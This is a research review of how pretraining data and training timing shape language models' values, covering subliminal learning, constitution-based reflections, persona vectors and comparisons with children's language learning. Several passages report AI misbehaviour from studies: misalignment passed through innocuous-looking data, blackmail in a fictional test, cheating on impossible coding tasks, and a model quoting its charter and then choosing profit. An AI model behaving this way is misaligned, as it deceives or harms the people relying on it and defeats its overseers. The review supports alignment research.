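In all these experiments, the text contained the harmful information, at least by implication. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

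Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary sentences can pass on a preference too. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and asked it for faithful paraphrases of sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes. A second copy trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for the other three animals. So checking that a rewritten corpus keeps the original meaning doesn't rule out this kind of transfer.

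The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Imagine a tiny network with two parameters, a and b. Its number output is 2a + b, and its liking for owls is simply a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.2. The student starts with the original a and b and trains to match the teacher's numbers. Each parameter changes in proportion to the gap and to its own effect on the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is:

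change in a = 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04

change in b = 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02

Training only on numbers has increased the student's preference for owls. In a different network, the number output might be −2a + b. The same gap of 0.2 would then lower a by 0.04 and reduce the student's preference for owls.

The same reasoning covers larger networks if the changes are small. Let Δ be the list of parameter changes that gave the teacher its trait, J the table of how strongly each parameter affects each output, and η the learning rate. A student that starts where the teacher started and imitates its outputs changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

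Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This is guaranteed only when the student and teacher have the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the related argument that the link between a preference and particular numbers is largely an accident of the network's initial parameters.

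Several experiments support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was very good at counting letters passed some of this skill to another copy of Qwen through answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

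Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They compared many pairs of small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters. The table shows the share of students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control model did, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

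| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect persists when the starting parameters change, but it is usually very small, though one student in the last group gained 61 points. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers, identical models had no consistent advantage. A corpus contains only the tokens the generator chose, not its full probabilities, so the figures in the table are the better guide for synthetic text.

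The signal may also be less hidden than the name suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in OLMo.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and that it usually weakened when the system prompt changed. A student with a strong preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find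 transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's parameters, so LoRA isn't essential, but a developer shouldn't expect the effect to appear reliably.

### A small model trained from scratch

A small model trained from scratch on synthetic stories starts from random parameters that it does not share with the generator, so the guarantee of overlap does not apply and subliminal transfer should be weak. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest this. A student that had completed only 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference, even from teachers that had finished pretraining. The ability to pick up a preference from unrelated data seems to develop as a model learns language.

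However, all their students first had some ordinary pretraining and then learned from a biased teacher for a fairly short time. None was pretrained from scratch entirely on a biased generator's text, which would have exposed it to far more of that text.

For such a corpus, the generator's visible habits are probably a bigger concern than subliminal transfer. SimpleStories contains little violence because of the generator its creators chose, and a model trained on it learns this from the stories themselves. Subliminal transfer is more likely when a developer trains a model on text that another copy of the same model wrote or rewrote.

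In controlled rearing, experimenters can deal with both problems by having the same generator, with the same instructions about its character, write every corpus. The generator's traits should then reach all the models about equally, so they cannot easily explain a difference between the models. If each corpus has its own generator, or only one generator is told to adopt a persona, the experimenter cannot be sure that the intended difference in content caused the result.

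### Bad examples in the pretraining mix

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied subliminal transfer of misalignment between models that did share a starting point. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to misbehave, then trained another copy on its harmless-looking answers. The second copy gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time when the training questions covered many everyday topics and 25.6% of the time when they were mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for the untrained model. The topic of the text therefore affects how much of a trait transfers, though some misalignment transferred even through mathematics.

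Askin and colleagues also tested how the pretraining corpus affects emergent misalignment. Here, unlike in subliminal learning, the model trains on the bad examples directly. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, and arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They then taught the model to give aligned answers for every task and subject area, before training it to give misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.

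All the models were taught the aligned answers after pretraining, but on the hardest task the bad behaviour still spread further when the pretraining text had contained more misaligned answers. When their share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the increase in misaligned answers in other subject areas grew from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the increase stayed between 15% and 18%. Prior exposure therefore mattered most for a skill the model had not learned well.

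The misaligned answers in this language are only different strings of tokens, so a model cannot connect them with cruelty or deceit as it might with real text. The lowest misaligned share was also 32.5%, far above the share of harmful text in a typical web corpus. The result fits the idea that post-training suppresses earlier behaviour without erasing it, but it doesn't show that removing the last 1% of harmful text from a real corpus would make a noticeable difference.

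## When values are introduced and whether they last

A developer can include text about good conduct from the start of pretraining or introduce it only when the base model is nearly finished. Waiting takes much less compute, because the developer can reuse one base model for many trials. Tice and colleagues found that documents about aligned AI worked almost as well in a short final stage as throughout training. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether that holds for other values and tests, and on whether values added late survive further training.

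### Reflections from the start of training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added comments from a character with chosen values to the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as autonomy, honesty and the use of power. A generator model read the first part of a web document and wrote a first-person comment on it, citing any relevant articles by number. These comments, which they call reflections, average 53 tokens and express an opinion about the text, whereas the safety reflections that Li, Tang and colleagues used only label it safe or unsafe.

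The researchers annotated 51.4 million documents, about 10% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Half of this text came from documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. The rest was a random sample of other text, so that the character would also speak when nothing was wrong. The reflections came to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the total. The classifier produced many false positives. When a stronger model checked 975 documents with the worst score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless. These errors probably did little damage, because each one only added a reflection to a harmless page.

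Each reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks the assistant as the speaker. The training software hides the reflection from later tokens in the document, so the model learns to continue the web page as if the reflection weren't there, and separately learns what the assistant would say about the page. The same token starts the assistant's replies in post-training.

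Minder and colleagues trained five models with three billion parameters each. One trained on the ordinary corpus, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents. The other three trained on reflections throughout pretraining, only in a final stage, or in both. The early and late models trained on the same reflections, so the quantity of reflections cannot explain a difference between them. However, the late stage took about 73,000 training steps, compared with 25,000 for the ordinary final stage it replaced, and its updates shrank towards zero as it went on. The experiment therefore changed the size and number of updates as well as the timing of the reflections.

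All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about harmful requests. The generator wrote the assistant's answers with the constitution in its context.

### What early reflections changed

The researchers wrote 678 questions about everyday situations, each with one option that follows the constitution and three that break it. In one, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. It can enrol everyone automatically, give out free bins before asking for a pledge, shame households that haven't joined, or publish the data and let people decide. The constitution forbids manipulation, so the last option is correct. The two models with early reflections did best, especially on the 217 hardest questions, while late reflections made little difference.

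The other main test used an existing set of dilemmas that the training text never targeted. In one, an AI finds that the results of a trial of a life-saving drug are fabricated, and can report this or hide it to keep the drug available. The two models with early reflections chose the risky option less often. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest among 16 values in their choices, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the other three models. In an audit of the dilemmas, only 42.8% of the original risk labels were judged clearly correct. Minder and colleagues kept only those labels, but the models ranked in the same order whichever labels they used.

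They also ran the experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. The table shows by how much the model with early reflections outscored the one with late reflections.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hardest constitution questions | About 7 points | 14 points |
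| Harmful requests | No advantage | No advantage |

The advantage over ordinary pretraining on the dilemmas grew from about 2 points to 18. At the larger scale, then, late reflections did not improve the model's choices on the dilemmas.

All three models with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) better than the two without. The models that finished on reflections resisted best. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

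The results on values concern preferences that may be very faint. When the researchers asked these small models to answer the constitution questions with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it was. The researchers therefore showed each question in four different orders and added up the log-probabilities:

score of an option = Σ log P(the option's letter), over all four orders

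Suppose, in a simplified case with two options, that a model adds 3 to the score of whichever option comes first and 0.2 to the honest option in either position. The honest option scores 3.2 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, a total of 3.4. The dishonest option scores 3 and 0, a total of 3. The method correctly detects a preference for honesty, but the model would still choose the dishonest option whenever it came first. For the dilemmas, the researchers also compared probabilities and shuffled the options. The 19 points are good evidence that early reflections changed what the model leans towards, but much weaker evidence about what it would do.

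### Persona binding

A character in the pretraining text is of no use if the finished assistant doesn't adopt it. Minder and colleagues use the term persona binding for the step in which post-training connects the assistant to the persona from pretraining. To test whether this step matters, they replaced the constitution-based answers in post-training with the original answers to the same prompts. They then calculated how much more the early model gained from the matching answers than the ordinary model did:

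binding effect = (early model, matching − early model, original) − (ordinary model, matching − ordinary model, original)

The effect was large for the AI-risk dilemmas and much smaller for the constitution questions and jailbreaks. Using the same special token in both stages made little difference. The safer choices in the dilemmas therefore depended on both stages. A company that trained such a base model on ordinary conversations would probably lose most of that benefit.

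A second experiment tested whether anything from pretraining reaches the assistant without help from post-training. For each of five articles in turn, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it, then gave the finished model prompts that should bring the article up. The early model still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, and it cited four of the five at least sometimes. The ordinary model never did, as expected, since it had never seen the article's number.

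The 21% figure shows that the assistant can use something that appeared only in its pretraining data, but it also means that about four fifths of the citations depended on examples in post-training. Citing an article doesn't show that a model follows it, so a model might cite the article on manipulation and still give manipulative advice.

Experiments with the smaller model are some evidence that the character matters as well as the subject. When the reflections were in the third person or only summarized the document, scores on the constitution questions were close to those from ordinary pretraining. But no version of the method changed the AI-risk choices much at that size, so these comparisons are little evidence about the most interesting result.

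Values and refusals also responded differently to tampering. Removing the direction in the models' activations associated with refusing destroyed every model's resistance to harmful requests, and the models with reflections lost the most. But the early models kept their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching had a similar result. Success rates for one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Value scores fell for all the models, but the early models stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

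### Starting part-way through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from SafeLM. One model had this material from the beginning. Two others received it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and a fourth had only safe text throughout.

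The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest models, both before and after instruction training, and safe text alone gave the least safe base model. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% was best. With a search that drops continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, however, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. The search works well only if the model reliably links the tag to harmful text, and a model that sees tags for longer has more chance to learn that link. Probes could also separate safe from unsafe text more easily in the activations of models that started early.

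A later start also means less safety material. The model that got this material from 60% of the way through training had it for 240 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for the model that had it from the start. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results, though it could still explain part of them.

This study seems to contradict the case for starting at the beginning, but Sam and colleagues measured only whether models comply with harmful requests. Their results on that measure largely match those of Minder and colleagues, who also found no benefit from an early start. Minder and colleagues found the early advantage in which values their models prefer, which Sam and colleagues did not test.

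### When trait representations appear

If a model represents traits such as cruelty only late in training, early text about values would have little to act on. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for these representations in saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for evil, the researchers had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, described as either malicious or harmless, and calculated:

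v = average activations for malicious text − average activations for harmless text

They tested the vector by adding it to the activations h while the model wrote about something neutral:

new h = h + c × μ × v/|v|

Here |v| is the length of v, μ is the typical length of h, and c sets the strength of the push. If the text becomes more malicious, the direction is related to the trait.

Vectors that could steer a trait appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method can only find them once the model writes coherently. The vector for evil soon reached its full effect, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. That is a large angle, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near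 zero. The early vectors could still steer the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the natural place to intervene, but their experiment doesn't test this because they did not change the training text. The vector shows that the model can portray the trait, but not which traits post-training will give the assistant. The results were also less clear for a second model, Apertus-8B, where vectors for evil taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the finished assistant.

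The smaller model in the reflection experiment, which has 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. That is several times what OLMo needed to form these trait vectors. Unless the smaller model forms them much more slowly, missing vectors probably do not explain its weak result on the dilemmas.

### Stress tests of late documents

Baines and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on late documents. Their AI dispatchers, which assigned crews to voyages, mostly stopped following a fair charter once 2% of their practice examples contradicted it. Conversely, when 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable crew only 46% of the time, half as often as before.

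Adding more documents did not solve the problem. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of text about the charter from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models of 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the mix of practice examples influenced the model's choices more than the amount of text did. The contrary examples also made the model give up the charter as following it became more expensive, which it did not do without them.

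These examples directly contradicted the documents, which is a severe test. In a milder test, the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in the practice examples, to see whether documents could teach the other two. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them.

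The researchers saw a worse result with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. The models read descriptions of eight rules and practised four of them. As they practised, models of every size followed the other four less often. Practising part of a specification can therefore make models less likely to follow the rest, at least when the rules are arbitrary. Moral principles may be less prone to this than punctuation rules, since one principle often gives a reason for another, but the charter results suggest only a modest advantage.

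### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of assistant training. Minder and colleagues did not use it, and they say it is an open problem whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

Baines and colleagues tested this on a 26-billion-parameter model, again using voyages on which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The charter documents raised compliance by 34 points when the model was trained on written examples, but by only 8 when it was trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In the second case, the model mostly chose profit. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Following the charter and seeking profit earned the same reward, so the training did not favour the charter. The model may have chosen profit because finding the lowest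 price is simpler than applying several rules in order.

OpenAI tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On conversational tests, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. On agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats, the average scores did not differ significantly.

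Oddly, documents about misbehaving AI improved behaviour. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily from later training. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than the behaviour they depicted, which undermines the simple idea that a model learns to behave like the AI it reads about.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a better result by training models on documents about the constitution for Claude, the company's assistant, and on stories about admirable AI systems. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a small Claude model, the versions trained on the documents still did better after reinforcement learning than the one trained without them. However, the models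 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests they had not fully connected what they learned about Claude to themselves.

Late training can also improve a model's behaviour broadly without any special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used for training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training after pretraining can therefore change more than the surface of a model's behaviour.

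### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | Text | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | Reflections, early or late | Conversations, then chemistry | Early values weakened but kept their lead |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Rewritten pages, refusals and tags from 0%, 20% or 60% | Conversations, then mathematics | Best start depended on how the model generated text |
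| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents about AI, early or late | Conversations and preferences | Both lasted |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | The same kind of documents, late | Reasoning training | No clear effect on agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A small Claude model | Constitution and stories, late | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Lasted |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 to 110 billion | Charter or profit, late | Examples or rewards | Easily overridden |

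Late insertion worked for Tice and colleagues but had no effect on the dilemmas in the reflection experiment because their documents were much closer to the test. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents from the test scenarios, so even a model that received them late in training had seen very similar choices. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and a model has to generalize from them to an AI facing a dilemma. Early training may help with that generalization and be unnecessary when the documents closely match the test.

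The direction of later training explains much of the conflict between the reinforcement learning results. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with their documents. The OpenAI experiment rewarded correct solutions to technical problems, and the dispatch experiment rewarded both motives equally. Values from documents seem to last when later training supports them, fade when it is neutral, and give way when it contradicts them. The reflection experiment also fits this pattern, because its post-training followed the same constitution and the only further training was on chemistry. Nobody has yet given a model with early reflections even a few examples that contradict its constitution, the test that most weakened the values taught by late documents.

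Neutral training alone can weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of their animal-welfare documents was no longer significant after 5,000 unrelated examples, whereas the early reflections retained some advantage after 60,000. Timing is one possible reason for the difference, but the reflections also contained about 500 times as many tokens, and post-training reinforced them.

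The results do not vary consistently with model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents introduced late in training to teach models that bad behaviour belongs only to a specially marked context. This reduced the spread of misbehaviour in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the benefit did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. O'Brien, Young and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings. Most of the other studies also rely on one pretraining or midtraining run per condition, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

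### If the effect appears only in larger models

If the early advantage on the dilemmas really does grow from 4 points to 19, a developer who had tried the method only at the smaller scale would have seen almost no benefit and might have dropped it. Baines and colleagues found a similar pattern with late documents. Their four-billion-parameter model did not respond to any amount they tried, but their larger models did. A negative result from a small model is therefore poor evidence that a method for teaching values will fail in a larger one. Gu and colleagues gave the same warning about trial runs for factual knowledge.

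However, two data points are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than model size. The number of parameters rose by a factor of 1.8, but the amount of text rose by a factor of 5 and the architecture also changed. Longer training could be the main cause. If so, a small model trained for long enough might show the full effect, and small-scale experiments would still be useful.

The advantage also can't keep growing on the same tests. An existing 35-billion-parameter model that was never trained on this constitution answered 94% of a sample of the constitution questions correctly without being shown it, while the three-billion-parameter models scored around 67%. The early models' values in the dilemmas also resembled those of leading commercial assistants, which acquired them by other means. Early reflections may give a small model preferences that a larger one would acquire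 without them. To show that the reflections add something to larger models, researchers would need tests that good ordinary models still fail, preferably ones that require the model to act.

Computing time is a serious obstacle to controlled rearing. A grammar experiment can use dozens of small models, but one run of the three-billion-parameter model took 160 processors about 40 hours, and measuring chance variation would take several runs of each version. A test that needs less computing could begin to separate the effects of model size and training length. Minder and colleagues have released copies of their models saved during pretraining, so someone could take the three-billion-parameter models at 100 billion tokens, give them the same post-training and repeat the dilemmas. If the advantage at that stage were already close to 19 points, longer training would not explain it.

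## Where the comparison with children fails

Some ways of teaching values to a model resemble a good upbringing. The developer starts early, tells stories about admirable characters and explains the reasons for rules. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose making all of pretraining more like this. They object that developers now give a model its abilities first and add values afterwards, so superficially that a clever prompt can undo them.

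In "model raising", an existing language model would rewrite the pretraining corpus as the experience of a single narrator. The new model would train on a passage that begins "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" and then quotes the novel, rather than on the bare text. An encyclopaedia entry on forestry would become a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains the subject and talks about caring for the land. The narrator would also talk with teachers, friends and other relatives. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to dilemmas in journalism and medicine. The same values would be present from the first token.

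Ordinary web text has countless authors. A model trained on it learns to imitate all of them, and the right prompt can bring out an unpleasant one. The case for a single narrator is that the model would learn every skill together with that narrator's values, which should make the skill harder to misuse. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments. They also warn against relying too much on the comparison with children, though they point out that humans are our only example of aligning a generally intelligent organism.

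*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) traces the idea of model raising back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers could build a childlike machine and educate it. Drechsler and Plump object that model raising gives no way to inspect or check the values it teaches. They propose writing some values as rules with priorities and having a program compare possible actions. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions break different numbers of rules, and prefers the action that breaks fewer rules at that priority.

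In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), and lying breaks the rule on truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie. If two actions break the same rules, the program reports that it cannot decide. Developers could turn these results into training examples.

Explicit rules make mistakes easier to find. In the published code, non-discrimination is a strict rule and protecting life is not, so the program would choose an action that endangers a life over one that discriminates but doesn't endanger a life. Anyone who reads the code can see this and change it, whereas the same flaw could go unnoticed in a model trained on stories.

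But the program checks only descriptions of actions, so something else has to decide whether a reply counts as, say, manipulation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a wrong description leads to a wrong decision, and that current techniques can't realistically verify the inside of a large language model. Developers can still test a model's values by watching what it does, as Baines and colleagues did with their AI dispatchers, but such tests cover only the situations someone thought to try.

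### The amount of language

Developers usually train a model on far more language than a child hears. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words by age 13 and compares this with Pythia-160M, a small open model that trained on about 300 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word:

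words in the model's training = 300 billion / 1.3 = about 230 billion

ratio = 230 billion / 100 million = 2,300

The estimate for children could be from 50 to 200 million words, which gives a ratio between 1,150 and 4,600. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of 350 million words by college age, which still gives a ratio of more than 600. It also cautions that the units are not really alike, because people hear words in a rich context and a model gets only the text.

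The ratio describes how much text developers provide, which can be much more than a model needs. Pythia-160M passed 74.4% of the minimal pairs in BLiMP after training on 300 billion tokens. On this test, at least, Paraskeva and colleagues' BabyLM models did nearly as well, coming within four points after only 160 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child hears.

When the amounts are similar, children and models still learn at different rates. Frank analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, and fitted this formula:

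log-odds of saying a word at age t = κ × log t + a constant for that child and word

Older children learn much more than younger ones from the same amount of speech. If every month of hearing speech counted equally, κ would be 1, but the estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with a κ of 1 and 72% with a κ of 11.

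Frank also trained GPT-2 models on 500,000 to 24 million words from CHILDES. The equivalent of κ for these models was about 1. On the fitted curve, each doubling of the text removes about a fifth of the loss that more data could still remove, whether the corpus is small or large.

One measurement records what parents have heard a child say, and the other records how well a model predicts a word. Children also get better at pronouncing words they already understand, so κ probably overstates how much their learning speeds up. Still, a difference between 11 and 1 is hard to attribute to measurement alone.

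Frank suggests that memory and processing speed improve with age, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. Better-ordered input is a less likely cause. Parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and training GPT-2 on conversations in order of the child's age did not improve its grammar. These findings are a problem for the part of model raising that arranges text from simple to complex.

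### Speech that answers back

Parents adjust their timing. According to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, caregivers respond to 50% to 60% of a baby's babbling. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports that 84 two-year-olds, each recorded for a full day, took part in an average of 829 exchanges a day, with a range of 100 to 1,721.

Mothers' replies to babbling affect what babies learn. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), some mothers of babies aged nine and a half months responded as soon as their baby babbled, while others spoke at times unrelated to the babbling. Only the babies who got immediate responses changed their babbling to match the patterns in their mothers' speech. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains that babies who heard clear vowels in reply produced more of them,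 and babies who heard words that alternated consonants and vowels produced more syllables of that kind.

Another experiment removed the other person. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, five- to six-month-old babies received an audiovisual imitation of their own sounds. They made more sounds over time, but only while the imitation depended on what they did.

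*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) compared live speech with recordings. Nine-month-old American babies attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes in which a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group scored 65.7% on telling apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't have, and the control group scored 56.7% (chance is 50%). Other babies got the same Mandarin material on DVD, with or without the picture, and showed no measurable learning.

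Only 21 of the 32 babies in the live experiment finished it. The true advantage could be between about 2 and 16 points, based on the published standard errors. The live speakers also made eye contact and used the babies' names, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the speakers' presence mattered.

Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, tried to separate the effect of a speaker's presence from the effect of their responsiveness. They taught 176 toddlers a made-up word, "modi", for an object hidden in a bucket. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script. Toddlers of 24 and 30 months learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room, and the 30-month-olds also learned it from an unresponsive one. Neither age group learned it from the screen, even when the speaker responded to them.

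That result conflicts with an earlier one. According to Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*, children learned new words over live video chat, and the researchers concluded that responsiveness was the key. *Touchscreens for Whom?* describes the research on interactive media as mixed. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 results and found that children up to age six learned less from video than face to face, by about half a standard deviation, though they warn that selective publication may have inflated this gap. They also found that live video was no better than recorded video.

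Other people's responses clearly matter for babbling, but having a person in the room may matter more for word learning. Young children learn relatively badly from recordings, which provide neither. A pretraining corpus also provides neither, yet language models learn grammar from it, which suggests that they learn differently from children.

During pretraining, the next sentence in the corpus stays the same whatever the model predicts. The social interaction in model raising is fixed too, because it consists of scripted dialogues in which the narrator's lines are already written. Pretraining does respond to the model in one way, since every wrong prediction changes the parameters, and in that sense a model gets far more correction than a child does. Reinforcement learning comes closer to a real exchange because the model's output determines what happens next, but it normally comes after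 pretraining.

### Words and the things they name

A child who hears "ball" can often see one, pick it up and throw it, while a model trained only on text has to learn the word from other words. To find out how much a child's view adds, researchers have trained models on video from cameras that children wear on their heads.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe a 2024 model trained on 61 hours of one child's recordings. One network turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training made each frame more similar to its own utterance than to the others in the batch:

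loss = −log [exp(s_match/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s is the similarity between the frame and an utterance, s_match is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, and τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between utterances. The sum covers every utterance in the batch. With τ = 1, suppose a frame of a ball has a similarity of 2 to "get the ball" and 0 to three other utterances. The fraction is 7.4/10.4, or 71%, and the loss is 0.34. The full method also computes the loss in the other direction, matching each utterance to its frame.

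The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. It did well on 22 categories from the child's own videos but only modestly on 64 categories of unfamiliar pictures. Vong and Lake then trained separate models on video from each of three children, about 500 hours in total. All the models learned to link words with objects, though some children's recordings worked better than others.

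*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model chose the right picture 81.6% of the time for 60 common objects (chance is 25%), but its vision network had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. When the vision network had trained only on the children's videos, accuracy was above chance but far lower. Linking words to objects therefore seems feasible from a child's recordings if the learner can already see well, but how a child comes to see that well remains unexplained.

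Most of the speech was also little help. An automatic rating found that only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the frame, though a check against human raters suggests the true figure is nearer 16%. A model trained on just these utterances scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Toddlers are sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which may help them pick out the useful moments, but the model lacked this ability, so the researchers had to select the utterances for it.

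Even without pictures, text evidently holds a lot of information about how meanings relate to each other, though it cannot show what a ball looks like. Frank and colleagues compared how similar nouns were in the model with adults' judgments of how related they are, and found a correlation of 0.31. A simple program trained only on the words of the same utterances reached 0.45.

Unlike a child, none of these models acts. Camera footage records where a child chose to look, but a model trained on it cannot reach for a ball or ask for one. Model raising doesn't change this, because the model learns from a sentence in which the narrator picks up a textbook in the same way as from any other sentence.

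### A source that has already learned

A small synthetic corpus can be much richer than its word count suggests. TinyDialogues is about the size of a child's language input, but GPT-4 wrote it after training on vastly more text, and a small model trained on it gets the benefit of that training in condensed form. The generator's fluency alone doesn't distinguish the model from a child, since children also learn from fluent speakers.

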